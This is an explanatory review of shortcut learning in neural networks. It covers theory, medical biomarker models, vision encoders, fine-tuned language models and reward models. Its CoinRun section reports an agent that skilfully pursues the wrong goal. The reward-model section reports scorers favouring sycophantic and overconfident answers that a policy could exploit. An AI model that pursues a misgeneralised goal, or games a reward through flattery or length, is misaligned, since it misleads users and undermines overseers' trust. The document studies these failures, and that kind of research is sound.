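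They then compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because some reliance on a spurious feature can be optimal when the core feature is noisy. Only reliance beyond that optimum counted as shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the other feature was equally predictive but more available, the networks favoured it, and with enough availability they favoured it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. It also appeared when an image network, ResNet-18, classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may partly explain why backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does, are such common shortcuts.

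Linear models showed little of this bias because the features in these experiments, unlike those in the two-weight example, were not perfectly correlated. Once conflict cases determine a single best set of weights, scaling up a feature changes how quickly a linear model reaches those weights but not what they are. Hermann and colleagues prove that very wide two-layer networks are biased toward available features if their units are ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input, but not if the units are linear. The proof assumes that examples with the same label vary very little.

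The amount of data also affects which feature a model learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest message that describes a rule and then the labels given that rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on background takes 10 bits to describe and mislabels 5% of photographs, while a rule based on shape takes 500 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the background rule's errors adds about 0.29 bits per photograph. With fewer than about 1,700 photographs, the background rule gives the shorter message, and with more, the shape rule does. If the background rule is never wrong, it gives the shorter message however much data there is.

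The paper reports that networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from one feature to another in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data can also make things worse, by making a complex but unreliable property of the environment worth learning. But networks may not always switch when they should. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a feature that was wrong 5% of the time, despite having enough examples to learn a perfect one. Either there was still too little data to justify the more complex rule, or training could not find that rule while the simple feature was there.

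### A proof with a shortcut and a harder core feature

Much of this theory treats a network as nearly linear in its weights, which leaves out how networks form new features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids that simplification in one case. Each input is a list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so neither entry alone gives any information about the label. The third entry is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of inputs, the conflict cases. The remaining entries are random.

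The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has weights on the entries and an output weight, which determines how the unit affects the answer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, trains both kinds of weight together. Every batch is new, so the network never sees the same example twice. With η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, training goes through three phases:

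- **Phase Ia** lasts roughly √(log *d*/*d*)/η steps. A unit's weight on the spurious entry may start with the opposite sign to its output weight. By the end of this phase, the signs agree in every unit.
- **Phase Ib** lasts roughly log(log *d*)/η steps. The spurious weights grow exponentially, because the third entry correlates with the label by itself and so affects the loss immediately. The XOR weights grow in proportion to their size too, but the initial push they receive is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the end, the network's answer matches the third entry on almost every input.
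- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The margins on ordinary examples are now large, so those examples have little influence, as in gradient starvation. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a factor of about e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average margin, while the spurious weights keep growing slowly.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on conflict cases as *d* increases. This happens within a number of steps that, according to earlier work by Margalit Glasgow, is enough to learn XOR when there is no spurious feature. The model therefore learns the shortcut first, and the shortcut prevents it from learning the core feature within that time.

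The proof for Phase II requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of conflict cases must shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. The theorem doesn't apply to a dataset like Waterbirds, where that share stays at about 5%. For a constant λ, the paper gives simulations and a simplified calculation. The spurious weights first overshoot, then shrink because of large errors on the conflict cases. In simulations with 100 entries and enough conflict cases, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500. Those units were largely separate from the ones that used the spurious feature, and the network never fully lost that feature.

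In the simplified calculation for a single unit, the XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are conflict cases. The rate is 0.40 if 10% of examples are conflict cases, 0.09 if 1% are and 0.014 if 0.1% are. Making conflict cases a hundred times rarer slows this growth by a factor of almost 30. If something similar holds for larger models, a correlation with few exceptions could survive any training run of realistic length, even though the exceptions would eventually correct it.

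The result applies to a much simpler setting than a large model. It covers one hidden layer, entries that are only +1 or −1, and one core feature competing with one spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect extending the proof to three or more layers to be difficult, and note that real data may contain many features of both kinds.

### Shortcuts as the fastest directions of learning

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) explains more generally why networks learn some features first. For any two inputs, it measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the inputs that training learns independently of each other, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the remaining error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where λ is now the eigenvalue and *t* is the training time.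 In the two-weight model with one conflict case in a hundred, the eigenvalues are about 9.96 and 0.036, and their ratio is the earlier factor of 280.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) for a linear network and data that form several round clusters. Most examples fall in large clusters where the spurious feature has its usual value, and the exceptions form smaller clusters. If the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, eigenfunctions that point towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so training learns them first.

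They also found that the imbalance can persist after training has finished. Suppose the centres are perpendicular to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster contains a share π of the data and the average variance within clusters is *v*, the size of the final weight on that cluster's direction is

π/(*v* + π).

When examples are scattered, a direction supported by few of them is hard to tell from noise, so the best linear fit gives it little weight. For example, if two clusters each hold 47.5% of the data and two others each hold 2.5%, then with a variance of 1 the weight is 0.32 for a large cluster and 0.024 for a small one, a ratio of 13. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, so cluster size hardly matters.

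Part of the reliance is therefore optimal for the training data, so even a perfect optimiser would produce it. This also explains why Hermann and colleagues, who measured reliance relative to the best classifier, found little bias in linear models. Lim and colleagues object that that paper's theory assumes small variance, which removes the effect of cluster size and doesn't match real datasets, where examples are widely scattered.

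Lim and colleagues use the same result to test an earlier explanation by Puli and colleagues, who blamed shortcuts mainly on the tendency of cross-entropy training to maximise margins. One way to counter that tendency is to penalise large outputs, which *Gradient Starvation* had suggested for the problem it studied. Lim and colleagues prove that, as this penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error gives. That boundary still favours the larger clusters, so controlling the margin may help but can't remove this cause of shortcuts.

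For more realistic networks, the evidence is only suggestive. A pretrained ResNet-18 aligned more closely with the leading eigenfunctions for "shortcut labels" than for the true labels on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. But Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by examining the network's predictions on test data, so it is less surprising that these labels were easy for the network to learn. Fixed kernels also strictly describe only infinitely wide networks, and the kernels of practical networks change during training. Even in the linear case, eigenvalues don't always predict how much the trained model relies on a feature, because moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

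### Where in the network the shortcut sits

If shortcuts were confined to one part of a network, engineers could repair only that part. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a part in four kinds of image network, each divided into six blocks from input to output. They trained one copy on clean data, in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label, and another on skewed data, in which it almost always matched the label. A ResNet-18 misclassified 2.1% of clean Waterbirds test pictures after clean training and 18.2% after training with the strongest skew. The researchers then asked which blocks caused the 16-point increase in error rate.

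Researchers trained hybrid networks alongside one network trained on clean data and another trained on skewed data. The first kind of hybrid takes its early blocks from the clean network and trains the later ones on skewed data. The reduction in error compared with the fully skewed network shows how far that network's early blocks had encoded the spurious feature in a form that made the later blocks more likely to use it. The second kind takes its early blocks from the skewed network and trains the later ones on clean data. Any extra error that remains shows how much information about the core feature the early blocks have lost. Moving the dividing line one block at a time gives each block's contribution to these two effects.

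No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. The paper's summary is that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one, and its measurements support the second part more firmly. With the strongest skews, the last layer accounted for between 67% and 88% of the forgetting in every combination of network and dataset. Encoding varied far more:

| Skewed feature | Network | Where most of the encoding happened |
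|---|---|---|
| Digit watermark on small photographs | DeiT-Ti | 80% in blocks 2 and 3 |
| Digit watermark on small photographs | VGG-11 | 72% in block 4 |
| Background of birds | ResNet-18 | 35% in block 5, 27% in block 4 |
| Sex of the person, with hair colour as the label | All four | 59% to 65% in block 5 |

It makes sense that networks encode a person's sex later than a watermark, because a watermark is a simple visual pattern and sex takes more processing to recognise. The dataset and the type of network together explained more than four-fifths of the variation in where encoding happened, so "early" often means only before the last layer. The optimiser and the frequency of the skew mattered most for forgetting.

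"Forgetting" is also a slightly misleading name for what the last layer does. The last layer's share of the damage is the part that disappears when only that layer is trained on clean data and every earlier block comes from the skewed network. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, that was about 11 of the 16 extra points, so most of the information about the birds must still have been present in the earlier blocks. This agrees with the success of probes on such networks and explains why retraining only the last layer can work. The remaining third of the damage came from the earlier blocks, mostly from block 5.

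All four networks were small image classifiers, and the results reported here are for networks already trained on a large general collection of photographs. Since the location of the encoding changed so much even among these four, we have little reason to expect the same percentages in a large language model.

### Fine-tuning a model that already knows both features

Developers usually train a large language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it for a narrow task by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. When fine-tuning begins, the model may already be able to represent both the core and the spurious feature well, so it is less obvious why the spurious one has an advantage.

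*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes an explanation for cases where all the examples that teach a task are written in the voice of a particular persona. The paper assumes that the persona is coherent, so the model only has to detect one signal in the input and shift its output in one direction, while the task is more complex. It also assumes that the persona and the task were independent in the original training text. The model therefore predicts the link between them poorly, and poorly predicted patterns produce larger changes to the weights. A persona with this advantage would correspond to the larger feature in the two-weight example.

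The paper builds a method on these assumptions and doesn't present them as measurements of how language models learn. They are compatible with the findings on availability, since a pretrained model may already be able to write in the persona's voice and only have to learn when to use it. They also suggest that if the persona and the task had often appeared together in the original text, the model would already predict the pairing better, and this mechanism would give the persona less of an advantage during fine-tuning. The model might already have merged the two, however.

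## What happens to a trained model when the features come apart?

A model that has grouped two features makes mistakes in cases where only one of them is present. The harm depends on how common such cases are and how people use the model's answers. The clearest recent evidence comes from cancer research, where two features that are hard to tell apart in a tissue image require different drugs.

### Two biomarkers in one tumour

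Pathologists stain thin slices of a tumour and examine them under a microscope. Separate molecular tests detect biomarkers, such as mutated genes, that help doctors choose a drug. Staining is cheap and routine, so researchers train networks to predict biomarkers from digital images of the stained slides. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined such networks in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

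In colorectal cancer, mutations of the gene BRAF often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. Tumours without MSI rarely have the mutation, so a network meant to detect BRAF mutations can score well by detecting MSI. But doctors treat tumours that have MSI with immunotherapy drugs such as pembrolizumab, and tumours that have the BRAF mutation V600E with drugs that block BRAF and related proteins. A network that confuses MSI with the mutation could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

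To test whether a network had separated BRAF mutation from MSI, Dawood and colleagues divided the patients by MSI status and measured the network's AUROC within each group. Everyone in a group has the same MSI status, so detecting MSI can't help identify the patients with the mutation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the mutation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for BRAF fell substantially within the MSI groups, and the AUROC for MSI also fell when the researchers divided the patients by BRAF status.

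Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, had already found the same pattern in other patients. They trained one network to predict many biomarkers at once from the slides of 731 patients, then tested it on 645 others. We can use their counts for the test patients to calculate how well a network could do by detecting MSI alone.

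| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 96 | 81 | 177 |
| Stable | 39 | 429 | 468 |
| Total | 135 | 510 | 645 |

A perfect MSI test used as a BRAF test would find 96 of the 135 mutated tumours (71%) and correctly clear 429 of the other 510 (84%), but it would misclassify all 120 tumours whose MSI and BRAF status conflict. For a yes-or-no test, the AUROC is the average of the two percentages, here 0.78. The network's AUROC for BRAF was also 0.78. For RNF43, another gene whose mutations often accompany MSI, the same calculation gives 0.88, and the network scored 0.86.

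The match doesn't prove that the network used only MSI. The network detected MSI well but not perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.93, so it probably picked up some other signs too. Among patients with stable tumours, its AUROCs for several mutations were between 0.60 and 0.70, better than guessing but much too weak to guide treatment. Gustav and colleagues also describe a tumour with MSI but no BRAF mutation that the network scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for both. For genes such as KRAS, whose mutations occur mostly in stable tumours, the network made the opposite error and tended to give low scores to mutated tumours with MSI.

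Leaving MSI out of the training labels barely changed the AUROC for BRAF, which went from 0.77 to 0.76 in one group of test patients and from 0.83 to 0.82 in another. Tumours with MSI often contain many immune cells and grow in solid sheets, so a network can learn to recognise these tumours from the BRAF labels alone. A network trained only on BRAF had an AUROC of 0.72 for BRAF. Training on many biomarkers at once raised this to 0.78, but that may only mean that the network became better at recognising MSI.

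### Tumour grade as a shortcut

Networks can also rely on a tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal its cells look. The researchers' replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* contain results for TP53, a gene often mutated in cancer, and for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that matters for treating breast cancer. The researchers trained the networks in the table below on TCGA, a public collection, and tested them on a separate collection, CPTAC.

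| Biomarker and cancer | Test patients | Model predicts | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, restricted by grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53, endometrial | TCGA | One biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial | TCGA | Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial | CPTAC | One biomarker | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial | CPTAC | Several biomarkers | 0.74 | 0.60 (high grade) |
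| TP53, breast | TCGA | One biomarker | 0.84 | About 0.73 (within grades) |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast | TCGA, White patients | One biomarker | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |

Another TP53 model for endometrial cancer had the worst result, with an AUROC among high-grade tumours of 0.70 in TCGA and 0.36 in CPTAC. A value below 0.5 means the model ranked tumours without the mutation above tumours with it more often than not. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to the link between grade and mutation, since TP53 mutations were more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA and less frequent in CPTAC. That can only be part of the explanation, because comparing only high-grade tumours should already remove most of the effect of grade. The explanation would work if the model ranks high-grade tumours by how abnormal they look, or if another correlated feature also changed between the collections.

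The breast cancer results have a different weakness. The researchers trained a separate model for each grade, and each had fewer patients to learn from than the model for all grades, so some of the fall in performance may come from the smaller training sets. This doesn't apply to the endometrial cancer results, where the researchers compared the same model's performance on all patients and on high-grade patients only.

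One reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations, rather than tumour biology, might explain the falls. In response, the researchers compared breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker. The groups differed little in age and sex, at most moderately in race, and more in grade. The researchers then repeated the analysis with only the 717 White patients, and the falls remained (last row of the table).

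If tumour grade explains much of a network's success, grade alone should do nearly as well. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, a press release on the research, reports that networks scored just over 80% on certain biomarkers, while predictions from grade alone scored around 75%. The release calls these figures accuracy, but the study measured AUROC, so they probably don't mean that four in five patients got the right answer. Pathologists already assign a grade, so the network adds at most about five points, and some of that may come from other correlated biomarkers.

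A shortcut can still be useful in medicine if doctors know about it. Dawood and colleagues accept that these networks could help decide which patients to test first, provided a molecular test confirms the result. Gustav and colleagues, who found a similar dependence on MSI, also see a use for their network in screening. This seems reasonable where molecular tests are scarce, but a screening tool that relies on MSI will tend to miss patients whose tumours are BRAF-mutated but microsatellite-stable.

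### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied features that people usually can't see, unlike the tissue features that a pathologist can see. They tested vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A photograph carries faint traces of the camera that took it and of later processing, such as resizing or JPEG compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding fine detail. These traces correlate with what the picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

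To measure how much such traces matter, the researchers classified each test picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled set. In one run, labelled pictures of the test picture's own class had the same processing as the test picture, and those of all other classes had different processing. In the other run, the pairing was the opposite. An encoder that ignored processing would be equally accurate in both runs.

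ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was not. Its accuracy after training on the standard collection ImageNet differed between the two runs by 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing. In the camera test, the network instead had to match a picture with one of the same kind of subject from another type of camera, such as a smartphone picture with one from a digital camera. Its success rate changed by 3.5 points depending on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original picture.

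These effects are fairly small, as are the correlations in ordinary ImageNet. To test stronger correlations, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each class of pictures one of 22 JPEG settings, then applied that setting to a chosen share of the class and random settings to the rest. Weak correlations did no noticeable harm. As the correlation grew stronger, the network relied more on compression and did worse on ordinary test pictures, but better on test pictures with the same correlation. Developers who tested it only on data from the same source would therefore have seen an improvement.

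When the compression setting always matched the class, the network's representations of two plotted classes were almost completely mixed, and the pictures separated by compression instead. After ordinary training, information about compression was harder to recover from deeper layers, but after training with a strong link between compression and class, it was easier. Networks trained with the JPEG link also encoded more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, although the researchers had not linked any of these to the classes. The networks seem to have learned to pick up fine traces in general.

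Among released encoders, the most sensitive to the traces were those trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP and SigLIP, and a version of ConvNeXt trained on class labels. The DINO family, which uses neither captions nor labels, was the least sensitive. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to DINO having no labels for the traces to predict, although the traces can still help it recognise two views of the same picture. DINOv2's training also blurs and recolours pictures, which removes some of the traces, so the absence of labels may not be the whole explanation.

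For some tasks, these traces are the core feature. Networks that had learned a strong JPEG link were noticeably better at telling AI-generated pictures from photographs.

The camera results resemble an often-told story about an army network meant to detect tanks. The network supposedly learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead, because the pictures with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. No one has traced the story to a report of the original experiment, and its details change from one version to the next, so it is useful only as an illustration.

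### Fine-tuned language models

Post-training is fine-tuning and any other training that follows a language model's initial training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three post-training methods in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked as good or bad.

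The researchers built artificial tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and answering questions about documents, and set the spurious correlation in the training data to either 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. On one instruction-following task, the average accuracy of three Llama models after DPO fell from 40.1% to 37.1% when the correlation rose from 10% to 90%. At 90%, the average was 39.9% after KTO and 32.9% after SFT.

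On another instruction-following task, all three models got no correct answers at either correlation level after SFT. After DPO, they averaged 11.9% at the lower level and 13.3% at the higher one, so the stronger correlation did not visibly reduce accuracy. But the models' scores differed widely. At the lower level, the smallest model scored 34.0% and neither of the other two scored above 1.3%, so we can learn little about correlations from this task.

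No method was the most robust on every task. DPO and KTO could be relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT did better on complex tasks that depended on a lot of context. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid shortcuts just by choosing one of these methods.

Sentence structure can also act as a spurious feature. Suppose most training questions about geography have the form "Where is X located?", while questions about other subjects have other forms. A model can then treat the form as a sign of the subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), by Shaib and colleagues, identifies such links between grammatical patterns and subject areas in language models. The links can lower a model's accuracy when a question about one subject has a form typical of another. They are easy to overlook because people who check a training set for balance usually look at the questions' subjects rather than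 their grammar.

### An agent that ran past the coin

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong answer, but an agent, which takes a series of actions, can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In the best-known example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got its reward for reaching the coin, but the coin was at the far end of every training level.

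When the researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles on the way, so it had kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place. The reward was correct, but a reward for reaching the end would have been the same in every training level, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured the coin over the end. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

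### Larger models and more data

Larger models and more varied data have not removed the problem, although both can help. More data helps most clearly when it brings in more conflict cases. Waterbirds, the standard test set for spurious correlations, shows why. Sagawa and colleagues' 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
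| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background is most misleading for waterbirds on land, because 98% of the pictures with land show a landbird, while only 85% of those with water show a waterbird.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the pictures would contain only about six waterbirds on land. Enlarging a small dataset while keeping the same mix therefore helps, as long as the mix contains some conflict cases.

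Developers rarely use all the data they could collect, and their selection can affect how well a model does on its worst group. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested methods that choose a small, informative part of a dataset. Different selections of a tenth of Waterbirds led to similar average accuracies but very different worst-group accuracies. Some methods rate how hard each example is for a network. Conflict cases tend to be rated hard, so keeping only the easiest examples would remove many of them. Keeping the hardest examples could weaken the spurious correlation in the selected data, but it did not reliably improve the trained classifier's worst-group accuracy.

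A larger dataset can also contain stronger correlations. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between JPEG settings and classes on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a much larger version with more classes. Across the four types of network they compared, those trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to image traces. The training procedures also differed slightly, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

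Another experiment kept the amount of data fixed and changed only its composition. It used three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Networks trained on the set with the weakest association were best at recognising the content of pictures and tended to be the least affected by camera type. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association did worst on both.

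The same problem appeared when the researchers trained networks on artificial pictures, which no camera had taken. The pictures came from the image generator Stable Diffusion and were all saved with the same JPEG settings. Accuracy shifted by 2.0 points with compression and 6.1 points with resizing, about as much as after training on photographs. The generator had probably learned to reproduce the traces in its own training pictures and their links to the content.

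There is less evidence on larger models. In the comparison of post-training methods, the largest of the three Llama models, with 70 billion weights, was the most accurate after DPO at both levels of spurious correlation. But its accuracy also fell the most when the correlation became stronger, by 4.2 points, compared with 3.2 for the model with 8 billion weights and 1.6 for the one with 3 billion. After SFT at the higher level, the largest model was slightly less accurate than the other two. These are differences of a few points on one artificial task, in models released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

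A reviewer for Nature Biomedical Engineering asked whether the cancer models failed because of the networks the researchers had chosen. The researchers responded by adding TITAN, a model already trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. Most of the results in the table on tumour grade come from models built on TITAN, so the extra data did not prevent the falls in score, though it may have made them less severe. On high-grade endometrial tumours in CPTAC, the two models built on TITAN scored 0.53 and 0.60, while the other TP53 model scored 0.36.

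Dawood and colleagues doubt that more data alone can solve the problem for biomarkers, because a model would need examples of almost every plausible combination. Ten biomarkers, each present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways. Even if all the combinations were equally common, 8,221 patients would provide only about eight examples of each. Some combinations are far rarer than this even split would imply. Only three of Gustav and colleagues' 645 test patients had a stable tumour with a mutation in BMPR2, another gene whose mutations their network was trained to predict.

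## What do reward models mistake for quality?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores the answer's quality. Developers train it on judgements by people or by other AI systems. They then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model has grouped quality with some other feature, the policy can raise its score by producing that feature instead.

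### How preferences become scores

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a judge preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these labels to scores. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a judge prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of each observed preference. This widens the preferred answer's lead. The loss is the same logistic loss that classifiers use, with the lead as the margin, so here too, learning an easy feature such as length can leave too little gradient to learn the others.

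The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the result. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious ambiguity. Suppose a judge prefers an answer that is correct, longer than its rival and neatly laid out as a list. The label records only that the judge preferred this answer. It fits a reward model that gives higher scores for correctness, but also one that gives higher scores for lists. As with the cow and camel photographs, only examples in which these features don't occur together can distinguish the two models.

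### When the better answer is usually longer

In a hypothetical set of 100 correctly labeled pairs, the better answer is longer in 80 and shorter in 20. A scorer that only compares lengths gets the 80 right and the 20 wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its loss is lowest when it scores each longer answer log 4, or about 1.39, above the shorter one, which corresponds to an 80% probability that the longer answer is better. Its average loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a scorer that rates all answers equally.

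Now suppose the scorer can also judge content, but only gets 75% of pairs right that way, whatever the lengths. The answer it judges to have better content should then get a lead of log 3, or 1.10. The best scorer adds the leads for length and content when they favour the same answer and subtracts the smaller from the larger when they don't. Since the lead for length is 1.39, the longer answer always scores higher. The most accurate scorer for these data therefore makes the same choices as the length-only scorer, although it is less confident when content favours the shorter answer. Content would decide the conflict cases only if the scorer could judge it correctly in more than 80% of pairs.

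The skew in real data is smaller. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate by Findeis and colleagues, who had a language model apply the rule "prefer the longer answer" to two collections of human preferences. The rule matched 57.1% of the choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers, and 57.7% in PRISM. Length therefore still helps a reward model predict the choices in such data, but less than it would in more skewed data.

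### Biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such reliance in five publicly available reward models. Four were at or near the top of the field, three from the Skywork series and one from AllenAI. The fifth, a 2023 model built on the older DeBERTa network, got 26.4% right on the RewardBench2 benchmark, while the others got between 69.8% and 89.4%.

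To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems, because an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. They compared wrong answers, averaging 184 words, first with correct answers averaging 171 words and then with padded versions of those correct answers averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher. The last column shows the effect of the paper's proposed correction.

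| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing until the correct answer was padded, so it was rewarding length. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and padding lowered their scores by between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Padding is a poor reason to rank a wrong answer above a correct one, even though a reader may reasonably dislike it.

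All five models were also biased towards confident answers. The researchers tested this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. A hedged correct answer should still beat a plain wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer should beat a plain wrong one because it is less misleading. But hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the models generally preferred wrong answers without the hedge. The drop in accuracy was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones.

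Sycophancy is a tendency to put agreeing with users or flattering them ahead of accuracy. The researchers measured one form of it by taking questions that the reward model answered correctly and adding the user's own suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still gave a higher score to an answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the lowest rate and DeBERTa the highest, but the AllenAI model also reached 58%.

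The effect of answer order varied more. In multiple-choice questions, a model's accuracy should not depend on whether the correct option is A, B, C or D. On mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the newer models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was at most 5.3 points for the newer models. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, DeBERTa favored the last option, while the newer models favored the first.

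The evidence on writing style is harder to interpret. For 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the reward. The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favour the styles of the models that wrote their training data. However, they did not match the answers for quality, so text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may simply have been better.

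### Removing a direction from the activations

The paper's correction assumes that a feature such as length corresponds to one direction in the reward model's activations. To find the direction for length, the researchers averaged the last layer's activations over padded correct answers, did the same for short correct answers, and took the difference. Let *p* be this difference, scaled to length 1, and *h* the activations for a new answer. The correction replaces *h* with

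*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*.

The product *p* · *h* measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and α sets how much of it to remove. Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along *p*. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations with weights *w*, the correction lowers it by α(*p* · *h*)(*w* · *p*). Because *w* · *p* is positive in a model that rewards length and negative in one that penalises it, the same procedure can correct both errors without retraining.

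For length, the correction narrowed the score gap between padded and short answers in all five models, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. For hedging, it reduced the average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. For answer order, it produced significant improvements in only three of the five models for each question format. Applying the corrections for length, order, hedging and stated confidence together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

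In a further test, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. The length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model. The correction had little effect on the strong models in this test.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether it had chosen the correct answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. The second model's preference for confidence had apparently been informative. Removing half as much left its correlation at 0.35.

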